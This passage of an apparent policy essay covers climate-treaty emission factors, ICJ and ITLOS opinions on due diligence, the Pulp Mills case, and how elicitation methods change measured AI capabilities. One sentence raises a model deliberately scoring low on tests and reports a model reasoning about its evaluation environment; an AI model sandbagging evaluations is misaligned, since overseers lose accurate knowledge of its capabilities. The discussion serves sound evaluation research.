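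The Kyoto Protocol, the Agreement's predecessor, fixed the factors at their 1996 values, which made a tonne of methane equal to 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Paris parties' 2018 reporting rules, decision 18/CMA.1, instead require each party to use the factors from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, or those from a later report "as agreed upon by" the parties.

The table shows what the last three IPCC reports make of one million tonnes of methane.

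| IPCC report | Tonnes of CO2 per tonne of methane | One million tonnes of methane counts as | Use in UN accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 25 million tonnes of CO2 | Developed countries, from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 28 million tonnes | All parties, by the end of 2024 |
| Sixth (2021) | 27 for sources such as cattle; 29.8 for fossil fuels | 27 or 29.8 million tonnes | Awaits agreement by the parties |

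When a country switched from the Fourth Report's factor to the Fifth's, a million tonnes of methane counted as 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 25 million, even though actual emissions had not changed. The Fifth Report also lists a higher factor for methane from fossil fuels, but the parties excluded it (UNFCCC, 2022), so methane from cows and methane from leaking pipelines currently count the same. For each million tonnes of methane emitted, adopting both of the Sixth Report's factors would lower the total of a country whose methane comes from cattle by 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and raise that of a country whose methane leaks from gas wells by 1.8 million. Governments would therefore have reasons to vote for or against the update that are unrelated to its scientific quality.

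Under the wording of the 2018 rule, new IPCC factors take effect only once the parties agree to them, although the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute describes the rule as updating the factors as the IPCC releases them. Past updates have been slow. A 2013 UNFCCC decision required developed countries to use the 2007 factors from 2015, and the 2013 factors became compulsory for everyone at the end of 2024. In a later UNFCCC decision, the parties agreed to consider by 2028 whether another update is needed. The Sixth Report's factors will be seven years old by then.

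Waiting to adopt new factors makes sense because an immediate switch could make a country miss its target without emitting more. Suppose a country has promised to emit no more than 75 million tonnes in 2030, including one million tonnes of methane converted at the Fourth Report's factor. At the Fifth Report's factor, the same emissions add up to 78 million. Under a dynamic reference, every government would have to recalculate its pledge whenever the IPCC published new factors. The 2018 rule is a static reference with a date for reconsidering it, which seems sensible for a unit of measurement. The same delay would do more harm if the figure measured how dangerous something was.

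### What the International Court of Justice held

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what states must do about climate change, and the court answered on 23 July 2025 in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. This advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but courts and governments treat such opinions as strong evidence of the law.

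The judges relied mainly on IPCC reports, noting that the participating states and organisations agreed that these are the best available science on climate change. They said that the best available science is "currently" to be found in the reports, and that each report restates it authoritatively "at the time of their publication". This wording keeps the reference dynamic, so newer findings can count before the IPCC has assessed them, and another body could in principle take over the panel's role. The IPCC acquired this role because everyone used its reports, without any treaty clause appointing it.

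Article 2 commits the parties to holding warming "well below" 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The court nevertheless held that 1.5°C is now the parties' agreed primary goal. At Glasgow in 2021, the parties recognised that the effects of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue the lower limit. In 2023 they repeated this and encouraged one another to align their targets with 1.5°C. The court treated these decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty, and found the result consistent with the best available science clause in Article 4.1. The parties' own decisions therefore did much to make the goal stricter without changing the text of Article 2.

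The court held that governments have only limited discretion over the content of their pledges, rejecting some governments' argument that they could include whatever they liked. Each new pledge must be more demanding than the last, and all pledges taken together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. The judges reasoned that rules requiring states to explain and account for their pledges would be meaningless if states had complete freedom over the content. The court also accepted that submitting a pledge on time is an obligation of result.

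Each government must do its utmost to ensure that its pledge represents its highest possible ambition. The court called this standard of due diligence stringent because the threat is so serious, but what the standard requires of a country depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. Carrying out the pledge is an obligation of conduct, which the court said requires measures reasonably capable of meeting the target.

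The court found that Article 7.5, on adaptation, creates no binding duty and only provides context for other provisions. But Article 7.9 requires governments to plan for adaptation, and the court held that they must use their best efforts to do so "in line with the best available science". The phrase therefore has legal effect through this duty of due diligence, even though Article 7.5, which contains it, is not binding.

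The opinion also describes what customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, requires governments to do with science. They must actively seek the information they need to judge the risk, although a government that lacks the resources to obtain and act on it may be excused. The court expects states to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk, taking account of its cost and their capabilities. This is close to a BAT duty, but there is no official description of the techniques.

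Customary law matters for countries outside the Agreement, such as the United States, which has withdrawn. According to the court, a state outside the Agreement must show that its policies meet its customary duties. Dorf was concerned about lawmaking power that a state cannot take back. A government can leave the Paris Agreement, but a court can still use IPCC reports as evidence of what that government should have known.

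### The law of the sea opinion

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) had already reached similar conclusions on 21 May 2024, based on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention does not mention climate change, but it requires states to take "all necessary measures" against marine pollution. A commission of small island states had asked the tribunal what this meant for greenhouse gases, which warm the ocean and make it more acidic.

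ITLOS held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, and that states must determine the necessary measures objectively, taking into account the best available science and relevant international rules, among other factors. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* explains that governments keep some discretion over what is necessary, but cannot decide it entirely for themselves.

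The tribunal also found that the IPCC's work contains the best available science, but cautioned that science alone should not determine the content of the measures. It required states to weigh other factors too. IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* lists the 1.5°C goal and countries' differing capabilities among them.

The two opinions agree on the source of the science and on a "stringent" standard, for which the ICJ cited the tribunal. They differ in what that standard applies to. Under the Paris Agreement, much of the argument is about a pledge the government has written. The duty to take necessary measures to protect the sea applies with or without a pledge, and Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* stresses that this duty goes beyond commitments under the Agreement. A coastal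 state could therefore keep its Paris pledge in full and still face a complaint that it had done too little for the ocean.

### How much is "utmost"?

Neither opinion contains a percentage for any country. Ridings identified this problem when she observed that courts call due diligence stringent without explaining what this adds. The ICJ noted that Article 4.3 does not specify precisely what counts as progression or the highest possible ambition.

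Suppose the rich country in the earlier example pledges to cut its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 60 million. Dividing the 114 million tonnes equally would limit it to 57 million, and dividing by population would limit it to 38 million. A division based on past emissions would give another figure. The Agreement's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" means that richer countries and those that have emitted more should do more, but it does not specify which calculation to use. The country can defend its 60 million with a calculation of its own, and no IPCC report will settle the question, because the disagreement is about fairness.

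The ICJ replied that the standard may be complex to apply, but that its elements, such as the science, the available technology and a state's capabilities, give enough guidance for an objective answer. Voigt takes a similar view. On the missing shares, the court held that states must cooperate to achieve concrete targets or a method for determining each state's contribution, which leaves the hardest step, agreeing on the shares, to the governments that have avoided it since 1992.

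The better reply to the critics is that the reporting rules for pledges require each government to explain why it considers its pledge fair and ambitious, and how the pledge goes beyond the previous one. The Stockholm Convention has no such rule for a government that ignores its guidelines. A pledge that is weaker than the last one, or that comes without an explanation, clearly falls short even if nobody can calculate the state's correct share. The standard is therefore more useful for identifying bad pledges than for certifying good ones. The critics are right that it leaves a wide range of defensible answers for countries whose pledges are neither clearly bad nor clearly good, which probably include most of the large emitters.

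### Disputes over how to describe the IPCC

The ICJ relied on summit decisions to interpret the Agreement, so their wording may matter more than it used to. A decision that names the IPCC as the source of the best available science could help settle what that phrase means in the treaty, while one that lists the IPCC among several sources would make it easier for a government to rely on a different one.

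Even before the opinion, Saudi Arabia and some other countries rich in fossil fuels had opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in UN climate negotiations (Civillini, 2024, *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk*). In Belém, the parties recognised the centrality of "equity and the best available science", adding "as provided by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change". In a separate decision on the stocktake, they called the IPCC's work critically important but also stressed scientific inputs from developing countries and reports from regional groups.

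Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records a complaint in the closing session about an "outcome that ignores science". Panama, Uruguay and others protested that the final list of indicators for measuring adaptation had erased two years of technical work with experts. The parties are free to do this because Article 7.5 does not oblige them to accept experts' proposals.

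At the talks in Bonn in June 2026, many countries criticised "coordinated attacks" on science by those with "fossil-fuel interests", according to Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026). Infobae's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026) reported on a late draft of the final decision from the next summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November. The draft described the IPCC's work as the most robust and complete assessment of climate science. It also recognised the value of a wide range of knowledge systems and called for more scientific contributions from every region.

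### Whether the next reports will be ready for 2028

The Agreement fixes the dates of the stocktakes but not of the IPCC's reports. The next stocktake is due at the end of 2028. In January 2024 the panel decided to produce its next three working group reports in 2028 or 2029, with the synthesis report to follow by late 2029. It left the detailed timetable for later, and governments have been unable to agree on one since.

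They last tried in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. The session overran, and Skea suspended it without a decision on the timetable or the budget. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) counts this as the sixth failure since 2024. The panel decides by consensus where possible, so a small group of governments can hold up a timetable that most others support.

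The EU, Brazil, Britain and small island states want the reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported releasing the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions in 2029. *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026), an AFP report in ETV Bharat, also lists China among the countries seeking a delay.

Supporters of a later date argue that a tight schedule would make it harder for developing countries to provide authors, review drafts and get their own research published before the cut-off. The argument is not only a cover for oil interests, since Kenya also opposed the faster timetable in 2024. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, said the aim was to avoid a report that was neither comprehensive nor robust, not to frustrate the process.

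However, the least developed countries, which have the fewest scientists and officials to spare, want the reports in time for the stocktake. Zambia suggested in Addis Ababa that this was possible with safeguards, such as not letting review periods overlap and giving poorer countries more support. UA.News' *Next climate report may be postponed until 2029* reports that over 100 scientists from 36 countries, including India and China, wrote in an open letter that they could finish on time without making the assessment less thorough or inclusive. This suggests that money and staff could solve much of the stated problem, although the panel has not agreed its budget either.

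If the reports are delayed by a year, to 2029, the first stocktake able to use them will be in 2033, and the pledges that follow it are due in 2035. The 2028 stocktake would have to rely mainly on the Sixth Assessment, which will be five to seven years old by then, and on smaller IPCC reports due in 2027. Governments could still cite newer studies, since best available science is not limited to IPCC publications, but they would have to argue over each study separately, without a summary they had all approved.

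In the Antalya draft, the parties said they looked forward to the conclusion of the IPCC's discussions and to more clarity about its programme of work. Most of these governments are also members of the IPCC, so they were in effect asking for a timeline that they would help set.

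## When courts use a technical benchmark to judge conduct

Courts rely on IPCC reports that describe the climate as a whole. Judges can make a closer comparison when a document describes a well-run factory, because they can check one factory's measurements against it, even in a country where the document has no legal force.

If a swimmer drowns at a private pool that has no rulebook, the family's lawyer will probably cite the national resuscitation guidelines in court. The guidelines do not bind the pool, but they are evidence of what competent lifeguards were doing at the time. The pool will have to explain why its lifeguard departed from them, or can cite them in its defense if she followed them exactly.

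### A mill in Uruguay and a European document

The International Court of Justice (2010) decided a dispute about a pulp mill on the River Uruguay, which forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. The two countries manage the river through a joint commission under a 1975 treaty. Uruguay authorised the company Botnia to build a large mill at Fray Bentos, and it opened in November 2007. Argentina complained that Uruguay had bypassed the treaty's procedures and failed to prevent pollution, and wanted the mill dismantled. The Court agreed that Uruguay had bypassed the procedures, but held that this finding was a sufficient remedy. It found no breach on pollution.

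Article 41(a) of the treaty requires each state to prevent pollution through rules and measures that are "in keeping, where relevant," with the guidelines of international technical bodies. The Court read this as a duty of due diligence, under which a state has to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor the companies it regulates. The reference to guidelines strengthens that duty. For example, the United Nations Environment Programme's principles on assessing environmental impact are not binding, but the Court held that Article 41(a) obliged both states to take them into account, which is more than the Stockholm Convention calls for with its own guidelines.

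Argentina argued that Article 41(a) also incorporated the Stockholm Convention's duty to use BAT, and that the mill did not use them. Uruguay replied that the mill was one of the best in the world. To judge whether the mill used BAT, the Court relied mainly on the EU's December 2001 reference document for pulp and paper, an early product of the Seville process.

Uruguay is not in the EU, so the document could not bind it as EU law. But both governments had described the document to the Court as the industry standard, and Uruguay's own permit of February 2005 required the mill to comply with BAT as described in the 2001 edition. The Court did not say whether the European Commission counts as an international technical body. The case therefore shows that a court can judge a state's conduct against a document the state never had to accept, but not that a court will do so when the state rejects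 the document.

### What the Court compared

The judges checked the mill's pollution in several ways, and the EU document supplied only one of the yardsticks.

| What they measured | What they compared it with | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution discharged per tonne of pulp | The EU's 2001 document | No evidence that the mill fell short of BAT |
| Pollution per litre of wastewater, and per day | Uruguay's regulations and the mill's permit | Within the limits, apart from a few readings |
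| Pollution in the river | The joint commission's standards and Uruguay's regulations | Some limits exceeded, but no breach attributed to the mill |

The amount of pollutant discharged per tonne of pulp is the best measure of the technology, because a mill can lower its concentration by using more water. A mill that discharges 10 kilograms of a pollutant in a million litres of water has a concentration of 10 milligrams per litre. If it uses twice as much water, the concentration falls to 5 milligrams per litre, but the mill still discharges 10 kilograms for the same amount of pulp.

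The judgment gives no per-tonne figures for the mill or for the document. The Court noted that the mill used the Kraft process, which accounted for about 80% of world pulp production according to the 2001 document. It also noted that the mill bleached its pulp without elemental chlorine and treated its wastewater in two stages. The Court then concluded that there was no evidence to support Argentina's claim.

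Argentina's most specific complaint was that the mill lacked a third stage of treatment, which would have removed more phosphorus from the wastewater before it reached a river that already had too much of it. Uruguay accepted that a third stage was feasible, but argued that it would harm the environment more overall by using more energy and chemicals and producing more carbon emissions and sludge. Both arguments fit the definition of BAT, which concerns the environment as a whole. The Court reported them without deciding which was right.

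The Court assessed phosphorus mainly by looking at the state of the river. The mill added about 15 tonnes in 2008, less than 0.1% of the roughly 19,000 tonnes from all sources. The river exceeded Uruguay's phosphorus limit, but the Court found no breach, given that the mill's share was small, levels were already high before it opened, and Uruguay had taken steps to compensate, including an agreement on treating the town's sewage.

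### Who had to prove what

Argentina argued that because the treaty took a precautionary approach, Uruguay should have to prove that the mill was harmless, or the two countries should at least share the burden of proof equally. The judges refused, holding that the party that asserts a fact must prove it, and that a precautionary approach may affect how a treaty is interpreted but does not reverse that rule. The other party should still cooperate by providing evidence it holds.

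This rule matters more when one side has most of the data. Argentina said Uruguay had much better access to the facts about the mill's discharges. The Court answered that Argentina had collected a good deal of information itself and could see Uruguay's monitoring reports. An AI developer's test records would not normally be public, so a claimant who had to prove that the developer tested badly would be in a weaker position than Argentina.

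A measurement above a limit did not by itself prove a breach. On 9 January 2008 the wastewater contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated organic compounds, more than twice the limit of 6. But the permit allowed yearly averaging, and the Court would not hold Uruguay responsible without convincing evidence of a lasting problem.

The Court held only that Argentina had not shown the mill to be worse than the document required, so its finding on technology does not establish that the mill met the document's standard.

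In *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), the two judges thought the method was flawed. They listed the finding on technology among several that the Court had reached by applying the burden of proof to questions it could not fully understand without experts. Some scientists spoke at the hearings as members of the governments' legal teams, so the other side could not question them as witnesses. The Court criticised this practice too, but the dissenters wanted it either to have the parties call experts who could be questioned or to appoint experts itself. They thought the Court's handling of the evidence made it impossible to tell whether Uruguay had polluted the river.

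In *Pulp Mills (Decl. Yusuf)* (2010), Yusuf added that both governments would have had more confidence in the Court's technical evaluation if it had ordered an expert report. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* contrasts the Pulp Mills judgment with the Court's 2025 climate opinion, which relied much more openly on science.

Most of the dissenters' examples of questions beyond a judge's ability concern the river, such as how detergents break down or what causes algae to bloom. Lawyers could more easily compare the mill with the EU document because specialists had already worked out what a good mill achieves. But the judges could not use the document to determine whether the mill's data were sound, or whether the river's condition justified a third stage of treatment. An independent expert could have helped with both questions.

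### Deep-sea mining and the newer rulebook

In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered how a standard changes over time. "The Area" is the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company that wants to look for minerals there needs a state to sponsor it, and that state must ensure that the company follows the rules. The Chamber called this an obligation of conduct, so a sponsor is not automatically liable for everything its company does wrong.

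The opinion describes due diligence as a "variable concept" that new scientific or technological knowledge can tighten. The standard is also stricter for riskier activities, so a state has to supervise mining more strictly than exploration, and exploration more strictly than the initial search for deposits.

The Chamber also had to deal with two sets of regulations from the International Seabed Authority, which administers the Area. One covers polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps on the seabed, and the other, more recent set covers deposits called polymetallic sulphides. The sulphides regulations require sponsoring states to apply "best environmental practices". The nodules regulations do not use that phrase, and their standard contract refers only to the "best technology" available to the company.

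The Chamber concluded that sponsors of nodule exploration have the same duty as other sponsors, although a strict reading of the regulations would give them a lighter one. It inferred from the newer regulations that the Authority's member states had become convinced, as knowledge advanced, that sponsors should apply best environmental practices generally. The practices could therefore be seen as part of due diligence, which every sponsor owes. The Chamber then held that the older regulations should be interpreted in light of this development unless there was a specific reason not to. In its press release, ITLOS (2011) described the duty as "equally applicable" to nodules.

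Although nobody had amended the nodules regulations, the judges interpreted the older duty more strictly because they treated a newer text on a different mineral as evidence of what states now considered diligent.

One objection to this reasoning is that, according to the opinion itself, different minerals may call for different standards of diligence. The Authority might have left the nodules regulations alone because it thought the risks were lower. The exception for a "specific reason" covers that possibility, but whoever wants the lighter duty would have to identify the reason. Because the same organisation wrote both sets of regulations, for largely the same states, the opinion gives less support for raising a standard by citing a document from a private body or a foreign regulator.

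Sponsoring states must take precautions "according to their capabilities", so a poor state may owe less than a rich one, but the Chamber held that this allowance does not cover best environmental practices. It worried more generally that if developing states had lighter duties as sponsors, companies would set up in countries with weaker controls.

### Why the same document helps both sides

Taken together, the two cases support an argument about written benchmarks that runs as follows:

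1. Under an obligation of conduct, a claimant has to prove how much effort was due as well as what the defendant did.
2. A technical document that the judges accept answers much of the question about effort. It does not have to bind the defendant, because it can serve as evidence of what others in the same position achieve.
3. The claimant can then compare the defendant's results with the document, which is simpler than building a standard from the testimony of rival experts.
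4. A defendant whose results match the document can use it to show that the effort was sufficient. The claimant then has to prove that the document is inadequate, or that the defendant knew or should have known of something better.
5. Due diligence rises with knowledge, so a defendant is safe only while the document still describes good practice.

The third step makes a breach easier to prove, but falling short of a benchmark is not always a breach. The EU lets a plant use a technique that its documents do not list if the technique protects the environment at least as well, and a defendant outside the EU could make the same argument. The document mainly shifts the job of explaining the conduct to the defendant.

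The protection in the fourth step was strong in Pulp Mills because Argentina had accepted the document. The Court treated the joint commission's standards for the river similarly. It assumed that the commission had considered the river's condition when setting them, noted that neither government had argued otherwise, and said that both governments should review the standards if they proved inadequate. A benchmark that nobody challenges is therefore likely to protect whoever meets it, even if an expert would notice weaknesses in it.

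Under the treaty governing the seabed, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage its company causes if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. A court would still have to judge whether measures that were reasonably appropriate ten years ago remain so.

### Meeting an old edition while knowing better

The EU document was more than eight years old when the Court gave its judgment, and in its findings on technology the Court did not ask whether the document was still current. Suppose a second mill had opened on the river that year and met every figure in the 2001 edition. Suppose also that the licensing ministry had a study on file showing that a new treatment had halved phosphorus discharges at three similar mills at modest cost, but had not acted on it.

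It should not be enough for the ministry to say that its rules were in keeping with the relevant guidelines, as Article 41(a) requires. The Court said that the reference to guidelines reinforces due diligence, so meeting them does not replace it. It also said that due diligence involves careful consideration of the technology a new plant will use. The Chamber's point about new knowledge applies directly. If Argentina could prove these facts, Uruguay would probably be in breach.

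Without the help of the benchmark, it would be hard for Argentina to prove its case. It would have to show that the treatment worked, that the mill could afford it, and that the ministry knew about it or should have. In the real case, Argentina's similar argument about the third stage of treatment failed to persuade the Court. Much would depend on whether the study came to light. If the EU had published a new edition that included the treatment, Argentina could have submitted that edition as evidence, and the Chamber's use of the newer regulations would have supported its case. An old edition therefore protects a state that relies on it more in practice than in principle, and frequent revision reduces the difference.

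The mill's permit named the December 2001 edition, a static reference, so an owner that met that edition's figures had complied with that condition. The government cannot rely on the permit in the same way, because it wrote the permit and its duty to Argentina continues after the mill opens. The Court held that a state must assess a project's effects and, where necessary, monitor them continuously throughout the project's life.

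There is a good argument for letting an old edition protect those who follow it. Companies and officials use a benchmark to learn in advance what is enough, and it loses much of its value if any new study can make them liable. Pulp mills also can't be rebuilt every year. But due diligence already takes cost into account and need not require installing the new treatment at once. The ministry could have met its duty by assessing the study, then either setting a date for the change or recording why the treatment was unsuitable. The EU similarly allows four years for updating permits, which gives plants time to adapt while still letting the standard change.

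A rule that punishes people for knowing more might also encourage them to avoid finding out. The Chamber held that a state fails in its due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of danger, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. This suggests that a ministry that refuses to read studies about better treatment should fare no better than one that reads them and does nothing. A party should be able to give the kind of answer Uruguay gave on the third stage of treatment, whether or not that answer was correct. Uruguay knew of the alternative, had considered it and could say why it preferred the mill as built.

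## How much elicitation changes a measured AI capability

The International Court of Justice could compare the mill at Fray Bentos with an EU document because a mill's discharge per tonne of pulp hardly depends on who measures it. Two competent teams testing the same AI model on the same tasks, however, can report very different results. To specify a good testing method, one needs to know how large these differences are and whether other testers find them too.

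### Five kinds of method

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can find the bug in a program that keeps crashing. They could paste in the code, ask once and grade the answer. If the answer is wrong, they can still change five things before concluding that the model can't do the task. One is the budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

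| Method | What the testers do | Why scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and examples | Ask for step-by-step work, or show some solved cases | The model works through intermediate steps, and the examples make clear what a good answer looks like |
| Tools and harness | Let the model run the program, and add software that feeds the results back to it | The model can check a guess instead of relying on what it learned in training |
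| Larger budgets | Allow ten million tokens instead of one million | Long tasks take many steps, and a low limit cuts off runs that were still making progress |
| Many attempts | Run the task ten times and take the best answer | Results vary from run to run, so more runs make at least one success more likely |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on similar faults | The extra training strengthens skills that the model has but uses unreliably |

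The kinds of elicitation overlap. For example, a harness that makes several copies of a model criticise one another's answers also uses more tokens and produces more attempts.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared many such methods by how much extra training would have produced the same gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much computing. Most of the methods gave the same gain as increasing training more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

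Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their figures are also old. In 2023, asking a model to work step by step raised scores on many test suites by more than a ninefold increase in training would have. Developers now build this reasoning into their models, and testers can adjust the amount with a setting.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an example protocol and guidelines on elicitation. It labelled the collection version 0.1 and planned numbered revisions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a checklist for its own teams in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. AISI advises researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. It calls elicitation part science and part craft, and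 finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models or tasks.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a test because of how the test was set up, so a test result is a lower bound on the model's capability. A better set-up might show more.

AISI tested how well Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could attack simulated computer networks, and stopped each run at 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected it to keep rising, so the score depended partly on the limit.

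A model might also deliberately score low. This is harder to dismiss now that METR (2026) has observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

A score can also be too high. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% right with one guess each, but 94% if it has ten guesses and the testers count any correct one. *The Capability Frontier*, a study of 21 models on 16 test suites, corrects both for single runs, which understate ability, and for the best of several noisy runs, which overstates it.

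Extra attempts help mainly when the person using the model can pick out the right answer. Someone whose program crashes can run each proposed repair and keep the one that works, so ten attempts are better than one. A patient who receives ten different diagnoses gains little from having the correct one among them.

### Larger budgets

AISI and the security company Irregular use hacking tasks to judge whether a model could assist an attacker. To test how much extra tokens help, they gave recent models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from one million to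 two million.

A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. A full evaluation costs much more because it needs several runs of many tasks, but a developer of leading models could easily afford it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) then looked beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five test suites with the same simple harness. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each suite, ten times per task. In five of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was right. In the other five, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could answer again in both cases.

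The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The first comes from raising the budget, the second from letting the model answer more than once, and the third from spending the larger budget on ten shorter runs instead of one long one. The three gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Test suite | Usual budget and larger budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Answering again | Ten shorter runs |
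|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a command line) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

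The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable, because McFadyen and colleagues used only twelve of its problems, so each one accounts for more than eight percentage points. The variation in the gain between models was also almost as large as the average gain.

The gains on the two software suites are smaller than the roughly 25% that AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports for the same suites because the two studies started from different token budgets. AISI measured the gain from one million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues measured it from the most generous budgets already in common use. Scores climb steeply between one million and ten million tokens and then flatten. The gain from a larger budget therefore can't be interpreted unless the tester states the smaller budget.

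The effect is strongest on long tasks. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects a common measure of progress, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, AISI put the horizon of the leading models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A tester who kept to the old limit of 2.5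 million would have understated both the current level and the rate of change.

By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget on software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimated time horizon. That fits the flat part of the software curves. It also means that no single generous token budget suits every subject.

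### More attempts

Letting a model answer more than once helped on all five suites, but the gains usually levelled off quickly. Three answers were enough to get 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while it took about a dozen on Humanity's Last Exam.

Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on that exam. Letting it answer again added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. But the feedback came from the answer key, and a question with no known answer doesn't have one. Someone writing code that either runs or crashes can get the same information simply by running it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend that testers give the model the same feedback that the users they are trying to imitate would have.

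They also counted a task as solved if any answer in the run was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most suites. On HealthBench, the models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. These gains are therefore real only to the extent that someone can pick out the good answers, although a small pilot suggested that another model could do much of this.

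Splitting the budget into ten runs works well for exam questions, which take only short attempts. Advanced mathematics and long programming jobs need longer attempts, and there ten runs beat one only when the total budget was close to its limit. The advantage of splitting shrank with newer models on every suite. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A written instruction to split the budget ten ways would have been good advice for 2025 models but bad advice on some suites a few months later.

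### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a suite of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, which people can solve completely. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses that handle memory differently. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories.

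ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the same day, reports headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The first score also comes from the highest reasoning-effort setting and the second from a lower one, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same row.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
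| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Of the two headline runs, the one with the better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The table also shows that methods interact. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with only the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter. A gain from one method therefore means little unless the tester states which other methods were in use.

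OpenAI had already described the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI sells the service that offers these settings and had reason to want a higher score. ARC Prize's later result with Astra makes the explanation much more credible, though both models are OpenAI's and both tests used the same suite.

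According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people made a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only the second figure came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because a shared harness is better for ranking models, while the higher score is the relevant one for finding the most a model can do. That maximum is what matters under a duty to look for dangerous capabilities.

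Other comparisons of harnesses found much smaller differences. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, with its own general harnesses, which it had not tuned for either company's models. Claude Code outperformed METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

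In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so the choice of harness would matter to a tester with a tight budget.

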